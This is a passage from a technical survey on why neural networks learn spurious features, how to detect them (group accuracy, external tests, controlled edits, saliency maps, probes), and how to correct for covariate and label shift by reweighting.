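With $p = 0.95$, this ratio falls to 0.1 when $t$ is about 6 million and to 0.05 when $t$ is about 14 trillion. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the rate is $1/\ln t$ times a factor that increases with $p$ in all their easy tasks without geometric skew. They call this second failure statistical skew.

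The leftover weight causes no errors on the four points, even if the backgrounds are reversed, because the core weight is always larger. It causes errors if the backgrounds are reversed and either the background is more intense than in training or the core feature is weaker.

To look for statistical skew in neural networks, the researchers had to keep geometric skew out of the data. They made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they leave the geometry unchanged. Even so, networks trained on the duplicated set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set. This happened with a simple network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

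The two skews probably account for every failure of linear models on these easy tasks, since the background weight vanishes when neither is present. They need different remedies. Giving each group the same total weight in the loss removes the statistical skew, because the first training step no longer moves the background weight. But it doesn't change the max-margin classifier, so the geometric skew remains.

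### Larger models and the cost of memorising

Equal weighting also had limited success in experiments that varied model size. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that all groups counted equally. For CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they fed the output of a pretrained network into a linear classifier with up to 10,000 random features. They also made a synthetic dataset in which they could control the noise. The table compares the worst-group test errors of the best small models with those of overparameterised ones.

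| Dataset | Small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 random features) | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average test error fell as model size increased on all three datasets, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen the large models. The small models did not fit the training data perfectly, and the one for CelebA had a worst-group training error of 12.4%.

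The large models classified every minority training example correctly but failed on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised the training examples, and suggest that training tends towards the solution that memorises the fewest examples. Qiao and Low later extended this argument to label noise.

Their synthetic dataset has 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority group, where the spurious attribute matches the label. Each example has 100 core inputs, equal to the label plus noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious inputs, equal to the spurious attribute plus noise of variance 1. The average of the core inputs has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples, so a model that relies on it has to memorise roughly 480 of them. The average of the spurious inputs almost always has the same sign as the attribute, so a model that relies on it has to memorise only the 300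 minority examples.

This comparison depends on the majority fraction and on how noisy the core features are relative to the spurious ones. With groups of equal size, the spurious model would have to memorise 1,500 examples, and larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones. Larger models did worse only when the core noise had at least as much variance as the spurious noise. Replacing the spurious inputs with pure noise removed the harm from greater size.

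"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" proves a version of the argument for a linear model with one core input, one spurious input and many noise inputs, which the model can use to memorise examples. The squared norm the model needs to fit the training data grows with the number of minority examples if it uses only the spurious input, and with the total number of examples if it uses only the core input. With at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, and suitable noise levels, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A reweighted model without the noise inputs can stay below one quarter. The theorem supports the mechanism, but it doesn't predict the errors in the table because the ratio in Waterbirds is only about 19 to 1.

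Reweighting does not change the large linear model, because the reweighted and ordinary losses lead to the same max-margin classifier. Discarding majority examples does help, because a model that relies on the core feature then has fewer examples to memorise.

The memorisation argument is closely related to geometric skew. Both compare the weights needed to fit the minority with the weights needed to fit everything. Fitting the majority without the background takes larger weights in the memorisation argument because the core feature is noisy, and in the geometric argument because some examples are hard, even though the core feature is never wrong.

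Larger models do not always rely more on spurious features. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied width and depth under ordinary ERM, without group weights, and found no setting where increasing size hurt worst-group performance. Larger pretrained models performed better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Size made little difference on CelebA or for models trained from scratch.

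The two sets of results are compatible, because Sagawa and colleagues also found that ERM had high worst-group error at every model size. Reweighting helped small models, but this benefit disappeared as the models grew. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) likewise found that extra parameters sometimes harm the worst group, but that larger models generally do better with suitable pretraining and balanced classes.

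Larger model capacity can also help when the core feature is complicated. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) used a synthetic dataset in which the complexity of the class boundary could be adjusted. Larger models were more robust when the boundary's complexity was fixed, and models of a given size used the spurious feature more as the boundary became more complex.

In theory, whether overparameterisation helps or hurts the minority group depends on the model. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed a regression with two groups whose inputs have the same distribution but whose labels follow different rules. In a model with random nonlinear features, overparameterisation always reduced the minority's error. In a plain linear model, it increased the error when the signal was strong compared with the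 noise. These results have limited bearing on spurious features, because the inputs contain nothing comparable to a background.

### Simplicity bias

A network may also use a background because it is simpler than the object. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if positive examples lie on the right and negative ones on the left, and four if the two classes alternate in five separate bands, called slabs.

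One experiment used datasets with 50 inputs, one of which was linear while the other 49 had five slabs each. Any one of the inputs could predict the label perfectly. The experiment tested which inputs a trained network used by shuffling an input's values across examples and measuring how well the network still separated the classes, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Shuffling the linear input reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all 49 slab inputs together left it at 1.0.

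The same happened with images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. Networks classified the pictures by the digit alone.

In these cases the simple feature was as good as the others in training, but networks also relied on it when it was worse. When 10% of the linear values were made uninformative, a classifier that used only that input could be at most 95% accurate, while each slab input still allowed 100%. The networks used the linear input anyway, so the bias reduced accuracy even on data like the training data. Averaging several networks did not remove the bias, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs.

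This evidence does not fit the max-margin explanation well. A boundary that used all the features would have been further from the training examples, but the networks did not learn one. The evidence doesn't directly contradict the explanation, because Shah and colleagues measure the distance between inputs and the boundary, and a network may still need large weights to produce a boundary that is far from every example. But it does mean that an argument about linear max-margin classifiers cannot simply be applied to networks.

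Later experiments on more realistic data show similar results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that models relied almost exclusively on simple spurious features, such as the opacity of a watermark on a portrait, and had especially poor worst-group performance. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks learned from a few low-frequency image components, although the many high-frequency components were better predictors.

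Counting straight pieces is harder to apply to a background with thousands of pixels. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proposes a definition of reliance on the background that does apply. Each input has a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the water around it, and the label depends only on the core part. Reliance is the covariance between the original label and the model's output when the background is kept but the object is replaced with an unrelated one. This covariance is zero for a model that ignores backgrounds.

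With enough data, ordinary least squares gives the spurious input a weight near zero. The model relies on that input because of the ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the weights to the loss. Suppose a core input and a spurious input each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the label is the core input plus noise. With unlimited data and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are 0.725 on the core input and 0.225 on the spurious one. Splitting the weight between the two inputs gives a smaller norm than putting it all on the core input, and the predictions are almost as good.

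If the variance of the spurious input is raised to 4 and the correlation stays the same, a smaller weight gives it the same influence on the output, so a penalty on large weights discourages its use less. Bombari and Mondelli's measure of reliance rises from 0.20 to 0.26. With many pixels, what matters is the variance of the background along its most variable direction. This variance is large for a patch of water where all the pixels get lighter or darker together, which makes such a background "simple". When Bombari and Mondelli processed the backgrounds of CIFAR-10 boats and trucks to spread the variation over more directions, reliance on the background fell.

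They also proved that, with enough data and under certain assumptions about the inputs, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where the model relies on the background and a larger penalty would increase that reliance. Tuning the penalty on held-out data from the same source will therefore select a model that relies on the background to some extent. Removing the penalty does not always help, because a very large model with random nonlinear features behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty even without an explicit one. In their simulations with 2,000 examples, this built-in penalty was about 0.05 for a common activation function, and the model relied on the spurious feature. For a nearly linear activation function, the penalty was about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero.

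### Which feature grows first

Simplicity and imbalance can reinforce each other during training. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analysed a small convolutional network in which the core feature has strength $\beta_c$ and the spurious feature has strength $\beta_s$. The spurious feature matches the label in a share $p$ of the examples. The network learns the spurious feature first if

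$$\beta_s^3\,(2p - 1) > \beta_c^3$$

The factor $2p - 1$ is the same as in the first step of gradient descent on the four points. To satisfy the condition, the spurious feature must be more than twice as strong as the core feature when $p = 0.55$, 26% stronger when $p = 0.75$, and 4% stronger when $p = 0.95$. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it quickly despite the imbalance. The cubes come from an activation function chosen partly for mathematical convenience, so the exact percentages do not carry over to ordinary networks.

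The theorem covers only the early part of training. By the end of that period, the network has learned the spurious feature and almost nothing of the core one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about early training for networks that behave almost like linear models. Neither result settles whether the network later learns the core feature to the same degree.

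LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the training of a two-layer network for longer. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of examples. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule known as XOR, and neither input is informative by itself. A third input, the spurious feature, matches the label in a share $p$ of cases, and the remaining inputs are noise. The XOR rule always gives the correct label, so this is another task where the network does not need the spurious feature.

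After a brief initial phase, the weights on the spurious input grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule grow in a similar way, but they start far behind because the constant part of each update is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. In the last and longest phase, the network already classifies the majority with a large margin, so the gradients from those examples become small and the XOR weights almost stop growing. As $d$ increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even when the data would be enough to learn XOR if the spurious input were absent.

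The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified analysis of a single neuron. In that analysis, the output based on the spurious feature settles at $\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}$, which is the right level of confidence for someone who sees only that feature. The network then gives the wrong answer a probability of $1 - p$ on majority examples and $p$ on minority examples. Each example's pull on the core weights is proportional to that probability, so the average pull is

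$$p\,(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

The gradient signal for the core weights is 0.5 before training. With $p = 0.9$ it falls to 0.18, and with $p = 0.99$ to about 0.02, or 4% of its initial value. This loss of gradient is often called gradient starvation. The core weights still grow, and in the simplified analysis they eventually overtake the spurious ones. In simulations with a large enough minority, several neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the spurious feature.

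### Which explanations compete

Most of these explanations can apply to the same dataset. In Waterbirds, the few minority images are easier to fit than the whole training set, the background matches the label in 95% of cases, and water is probably simpler to recognise than a species of bird. So geometric skew, statistical skew and simplicity bias could each contribute to a low worst-group accuracy, and one cannot tell from that accuracy how much each contributes.

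They do make different predictions about more data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length for a model is a fixed cost $L$, the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus an average cost $D$ for each of the $N$ examples, which is higher the worse the model predicts. A complex core feature replaces a simple spurious one when

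$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}}$$

If the core model takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves half a bit per example, the switch happens at 20,000 examples. More data helps here because the core feature is the better predictor. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, the colour was both simpler and more predictive than the shape, so no number of examples would cause a switch to the shape.

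More data can also make a network rely more on a spurious feature. Marty and colleagues added watermarks to coloured digits, and the watermarks predicted the label better than the shape did but were complicated to learn. Networks relied most on the shape at intermediate dataset sizes and gradually switched to the watermarks with more data. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were not fully independent of the networks' behaviour, because the researchers estimated each feature's complexity from how quickly networks learned that feature on its own.

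Researchers disagree most sharply about where simplicity bias comes from. Deng and colleagues, like LaBonte and Muthukumar, derive the order of learning from gradient descent. But *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* describes earlier work in which gradient-free methods also found simple solutions. That work suggests a "volume hypothesis" that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites related findings that even untrained networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, though this depends on their activation functions.

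If so, gradient descent is not necessary for simplicity bias, but it can affect how strong the bias is. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that larger training steps made networks more robust on tasks where the core features determine the label. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more even rates, on handwritten digits with a spurious pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but SGD did better when it was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and SGD concentrated on it. Choosing between the two optimisers therefore requires some idea of which feature is dominant.

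## How to find out which features a trained model uses

A random test split cannot show that a model relies on a spurious feature, because the test data contain the same correlation as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives an extreme example. The researchers trained a network to recognise cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. They chose the images so that the hospital matched the label 98% of the time. The network was 99.0% accurate on validation images with the same correlation. It was only 55.3% accurate, little better than guessing, on test images where each hospital supplied as many healthy samples as cancerous ones.

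A practitioner can start with checks that need only labelled data, then move on to those that need access to the model's internals.

### Accuracy by group

Comparing accuracy across groups requires test examples marked with both the label and the suspected attribute. A model that relies on the attribute does badly in groups where the attribute usually goes with a different label, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If accuracy is low in only one of these groups, the birds in it may simply be harder to recognise.

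The examples must be new to the model. In seven of the study's nine experiments, the network classified every training image correctly, even in the smallest groups, but its accuracy on the worst group of test images was between 1.0% and 42.1%. Each group also needs enough examples. Most of the validation sets had only two images in each rare group, so accuracy there could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used 100 test images, with 25 in each of four groups. For a group of that size, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

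Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray suggests that a doctor has already diagnosed one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing groups this way relies on the group labels, here whether each image shows a drain, and those labels can be wrong.

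Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, when they tested a classifier built on MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text. But their drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from another network, and three of the five images they inspected showed a drain despite a "no drain" label.

Even with perfect labels, a small gap in AUC between patients with and without drains would be weak evidence that the model ignores drains. If a drain raised the score of every patient who has one by the same amount, the ranking of patients within each group would stay the same, and so would each group's AUC, however large the increase. Comparing the two groups' false alarm rates at a fixed threshold is more informative.

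### Accuracy in a held-out environment

The next check is to test the model on labelled data from a hospital, site or year that supplied no training data. This works without guessing the spurious feature in advance. A large fall in accuracy may mean the model relies on a spurious feature, but blurrier images or different labelling rules could also cause it.

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and audited them. The COVID-19-positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites. The negative images came from 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital. Each source supplied only one label, so anything that identified the source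 also identified the label.

The networks did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish data, where images with both labels came from the same region, and tested them on the first dataset. Performance again fell sharply. The Spanish images still came from a separate collection for each label, and the two collections covered different periods and hospitals.

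The researchers also tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals, and neither did models that predicted only COVID-19 instead of several diseases at once. The labels could also have contributed to the gap, because many of the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients might have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only cases where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

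A good result at a new hospital can also be misleading, because a spurious feature may still work there. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, could still do so at new hospitals. If sex or beam direction is related to COVID-19 in both the training data and the external data, a model can exploit it and pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the rest came from features like these.

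It is unclear whether such models affected any patients. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but may have used it only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because most diagnoses relied on laboratory tests.

A later comparison shows how misleading internal results can be. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained one model on COVIDx, a public dataset from the COVID-Net project. They trained another on images from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months. These are the AUCs:

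| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Spain | Multi-institution dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Someone who compared only the internal scores would have chosen the model that was far worse everywhere else.

If every source supplies both labels, it is also possible to simulate a new environment by resampling. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, do this for text classifiers, using datasets such as clinical notes that may mention drug abuse. They measure the link between source $Z$ and label $Y$ by

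$$\log \alpha = \log \frac{P(Y=1 \mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)}$$

and create test sets with different values of it. Suppose that two clinics supply equal numbers of notes, and that 80% of the notes from one and 20% from the other mention drug abuse. Then $\log \alpha$ is 1.39. A classifier that only recognises the clinic, perhaps from an acronym its doctors use, is 80% accurate. Its accuracy falls to 50% when $\log \alpha$ is zero and to 20% when the two rates are swapped, while a classifier that ignores the clinic stays equally accurate throughout. Because the test sets differ only in this link, a steady decline is easier to interpret than a drop at a new hospital, where many things change at once. Tan and colleagues found that ERM is vulnerable to this kind of shift.

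### Controlled edits

An edit that changes only the suspected feature gives more direct evidence. If the prediction changes, the model used that feature for that input.

X-rays often carry a marker showing the patient's left or right side. In the X-rays DeGrave and colleagues used, the marker's style differed between sources. They swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the image without the disease, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the other image, dividing the odds by about 280.

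Any visible change to an image might affect a network's output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the score of the COVID-19 image as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the score of the other image more. The researchers ran a similar test on posture, because the shoulders tended to appear higher in the COVID-19 images. Moving the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to the top corners of the image raised the log-odds by 6.57, more than all but four of 1,000 random patches did.

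Even a millionfold increase in the odds may not change the diagnosis. If the odds started at one in a billion, they would still be only one in a thousand. Such figures also come from individual images, so we can't tell from them how often a marker determines the outcome. Running the same edit on the whole test set and counting the predictions that flip would help show this.

The same approach could test a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. To find out whether length raises the score, someone could pad each answer with sentences that add nothing. Padding makes an answer slightly worse, so a higher average score would be good evidence that the model rewards length. An unchanged score would be harder to interpret, because a penalty for padding might cancel out a bonus for length.

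Editing images by hand can only test features that someone already suspects. DeGrave and colleagues looked for further candidates with a generative adversarial network, which learned to make images without COVID-19 resemble images with it, and the reverse. The network altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, which shows that the alterations together affected the classifiers' output, but not how much each one contributed.

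*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used a related method that changes an image just enough to flip a model's prediction. A person then judges whether the true class has changed. If a network now predicts "smiling" but the mouth is the same and only a watermark is bolder, the network relied on the watermark. The share of edits that change the true class measures how far the model relies on the right features. The method needs no group labels, but it does need many judgements, about 4,000 for four edits to each of 1,000 images. The researchers used a network trained on balanced data as the judge instead of an expert, but such a network would rarely be available in practice.

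Contrast and sharpness are harder to edit separately because they also affect how the signs of disease appear, so Zhang and colleagues built detectors for them. They randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays in half, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since none of the patients had any findings, the network could learn only the alteration. The detectors had AUCs close to 0.5 on the Henry Ford data, as they should if contrast and sharpness are unrelated to COVID-19 there. After the researchers altered the images of one class, the detectors separated the classes perfectly.

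On COVIDx, the sharpness detector distinguished patients with and without COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81. On the three external datasets in the table, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. This is a check on the data, so it can reveal a problem before anyone trains a model. It doesn't prove that the COVIDx model failed because of contrast or sharpness, since the two training sets differed in other ways.

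The contrast detector also separated real normal X-rays from realistic synthetic ones almost perfectly, so an edit made by a generative model may change the contrast as well as the feature of interest.

### Attribution maps and clusters of maps

An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each pixel a number for its contribution to one prediction. It needs access to the model but no group labels, and it can suggest features that nobody suspected. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, which gives input $i$ the attribution

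$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $x'$ is a randomly chosen reference image and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method moves gradually from the reference to the actual image and measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way.

In a linear model, an input's attribution is its weight times its difference from the average reference value. The pooled rule from the regression example is $\tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$. With an average reference of zero, $X_1 = 4$ and $X_2 = 8$ have attributions of 0.25 and 7.5, so the map correctly highlights $X_2$. But if $X_2$ is 0, its attribution is also 0, even though the rule depends on it as much as before. A map can therefore miss a spurious feature that the model uses, because the feature is absent from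 that image or close to its average value.

In the COVID-19 study, some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted side markers, the bottom corners of the image or the diaphragm. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, warned that a model may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only after looking at many. The maps also show which regions of an image affect the model's output, but not which features in those regions do. A lung could be highlighted because of signs of pneumonia or because of the contrast produced by a particular scanner.

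A saliency map may not depend much on what the model has learned. One can test this by replacing the weights in the network's final layers with random ones and computing the map again, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) did for 200 X-rays. If the two maps are nearly the same, the original reveals little about what those layers learned.

To avoid inspecting thousands of maps, a practitioner can cluster them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes a map for every image and links each map to the most similar ones. It then uses these links to describe each map by a few numbers, so that maps with similar patterns get similar numbers. If the maps in one cluster of "smiling" portraits centre on the mouth and those in another centre on a watermark, the model probably has two ways of recognising a smile. The clusters can then serve as group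 labels.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested only one tool for finding groups, SpRAy, so it does not compare SpRAy with alternatives. The study compared five correction methods, four of which need group labels, and used SpRAy to see whether those labels could be obtained without annotating every image. All but one of the datasets had two versions, one with a rare group in each class and one with a rare group in a single class. The last column gives the share of correct labels in the group that SpRAy labelled least accurately.

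| Task | Spurious feature | Rare groups | Correct labels, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Both classes | 81.8% |
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | One class | 98.4% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | Both classes | 20.0% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | One class | No usable labels |
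| Blond or not | Gender | Both versions | No usable labels |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour of the slide | Both classes | Usable labels for one class only |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour of the slide | One class | 64.5% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | Original data | 63.4% |

SpRAy worked well only for the simplest feature. In the worst case, only 6 of the 30 images assigned to a rare group belonged there.

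Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They also had to try many settings, especially different network layers to take the maps from. Clearer maps did not reliably give better clusters. The researchers already knew which feature to look for, and someone without that knowledge might not have recognised the right clusters.

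Some of the failures could be useful in practice. The researchers were looking for other features, but SpRAy grouped the tissue images by a black bar that by chance appeared in only one class, and the portraits by background colour. A practitioner would probably want to know about both.

### Probes of the representation

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to predict an attribute from a network's representation. If it succeeds, the representation contains information about the attribute, but the network may not use that information. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, and the final layer gives the bird number a weight of 1 and the background number a weight of 0. A probe could predict the background perfectly even though the background number has no effect on the network's prediction.

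Correlated labels can also make a probe appear to find a feature that the representation doesn't contain. On the Waterbirds training set, for example, a probe could predict the background with 95% accuracy from a representation that contained only the type of bird, because the two usually match. Training and testing the probe within a single class removes this problem.

To get closer to what the network uses, a researcher can combine the probe with the network's gradient. The weights of a linear probe define a direction $v$ in the representation, called a concept activation vector, along which the attribute changes. The network's sensitivity to it is

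$$S = \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v$$

where $a$ is the representation of one input and $f(a)$ is the network's output computed from it. In the example with two numbers, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the background direction is $(0, 1)$, so $S$ is zero. In a real network, $v$ may mix the background with other features, and a non-zero value could come from any of them. With few or noisy examples, the direction is especially unreliable.

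Probes can also suggest where in a network an attribute begins to matter. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to successive stages of MedCLIP's image network and trained each to predict a disease. For collapsed lungs, the probes' confidence was similar in images with and without drains until the thirteenth of the sixteen blocks, where it began to diverge. In a second dataset, where the suspected feature was the type of scanner, confidence rose sharply at the third block. The pattern fits earlier experiments in which networks picked up image-wide noise in early layers and small objects in later ones. But the scanner result is weak evidence, because one of the two scanner groups had only four patients with a collapsed lung in the test set, and images from that scanner also had the letter "R" in the corner.

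## Reweighting training data to match a known target

With unlabelled inputs from the target, one can make the training data resemble them by giving more weight to the kinds of example common in the target. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and it is the oldest form of domain adaptation. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when weighting improves a model fitted by maximum likelihood.

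### The weighting identity

Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of the inputs in the source and the target. Under covariate shift, $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both, so the target risk of a model $f$ is

$$R_T(f) = \int \sum_y \ell(f(x), y)\,P(y \mid x)\,q(x)\,dx = \int \sum_y \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x), y)\,P(y \mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side is an average over the source in which each example's loss is weighted by $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. A practitioner can therefore estimate the target risk from labelled source data and train a model by minimising $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$. The second step divides by $p(x)$, so the source must contain every kind of input that occurs in the target.

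Suppose that night scenes make up 10% of a labelled set of wildlife pictures (the source) and 60% of the unlabelled pictures from a new camera (the target), and that the two sets don't differ in any other way. Each night picture in the source then gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each day picture gets 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. A model with an error of 5% by day and 30% by night has an average error of 7.5% in the source. The weighted average is 20%, which is the model's error in the target.

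### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Densities of images are very hard to estimate, but the weights depend only on their ratio, and an ordinary classifier can supply that. The practitioner merges the $n$ source inputs with the $m$ target inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If $c(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ came from the target, Bayes' rule gives

$$c(x) = \frac{m\,q(x)}{n\,p(x) + m\,q(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(x) = \frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}$$

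In the wildlife example, the merged data contain 100 night pictures from the source and 300 from the target. A good classifier gives each night picture a $c$ of 0.75, which is odds of 3. Multiplying these odds by 1,000/500 gives the weight of 6.

The formula gives exact weights only if the classifier's probabilities are right. Lipton and colleagues call the method a heuristic, because nothing guarantees that the estimated weights are correct. Computing the weights on examples that the classifier did not train on helps, because a classifier that has memorised its training examples gives them probabilities close to 0 or 1.

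### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the same derivation works with labels in place of inputs, and each example's weight is $w(y) = q(y)/p(y)$. Nobody can count the labels in an unlabelled target, but Lipton and colleagues recover their frequencies from the predictions of an existing model, which need not be accurate. Since the inputs for each label have the same distribution as before, the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. If $\hat{y}$ is its prediction,

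$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_y p(\hat{y} \mid y)\,q(y) = \sum_y p(\hat{y}, y)\,w(y)$$

This is a set of linear equations $\mu = Cw$. The confusion matrix $C$ holds the share of source examples with each combination of prediction and true label, and $\mu$ holds the share of target examples with each prediction.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 held-out source patients have pneumonia. The model flags 160 of them and 80 of the 800 others, so it detects 80% of cases and has a false alarm rate of 10%. In the target it flags 45% of patients. If the target rate of pneumonia is $q$, then

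$$0.8\,q + 0.1\,(1 - q) = 0.45$$

and $q$ is 50%. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for patients with pneumonia and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the rest.

The full procedure is:

1. Split the labelled source data in half and train a model on one half.
2. Compute the confusion matrix on the other half. If it is close to singular, meaning that the equations barely determine the weights, set all the weights to 1 and stop.
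3. Run the model on the target inputs, count its predictions and solve for the weights.
4. Replace negative weights with zero and retrain the model with the weighted loss.

Negative weights can arise by chance when a class is rare in the target. If the model flagged only 8% of target patients, less than its false alarm rate, the estimated rate of pneumonia would be −3%. Training with the resulting negative weight would reward the model for misclassifying training patients who have pneumonia.

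If the model's probabilities are accurate, it does not need to be retrained. By Bayes' rule, the adjusted odds of pneumonia are the predicted odds multiplied by the ratio of the two weights, which is 4 here, so a predicted probability of 30% becomes 63%.

The method assumes label shift, source examples of every label that occurs in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix. A weak model may have an invertible matrix and still give poor estimates. With 400 target patients, the flagged share has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Solving for $q$ divides this error by the gap between the detection and false alarm rates, so the estimate has a standard error of 3.6 points when the gap is 0.7 and 25 points when it is 0.1.

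*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes several alternatives to inverting this matrix. One uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions, another penalises weights far from 1, and a third estimates the label frequencies by maximum likelihood.

### Missing overlap and huge weights

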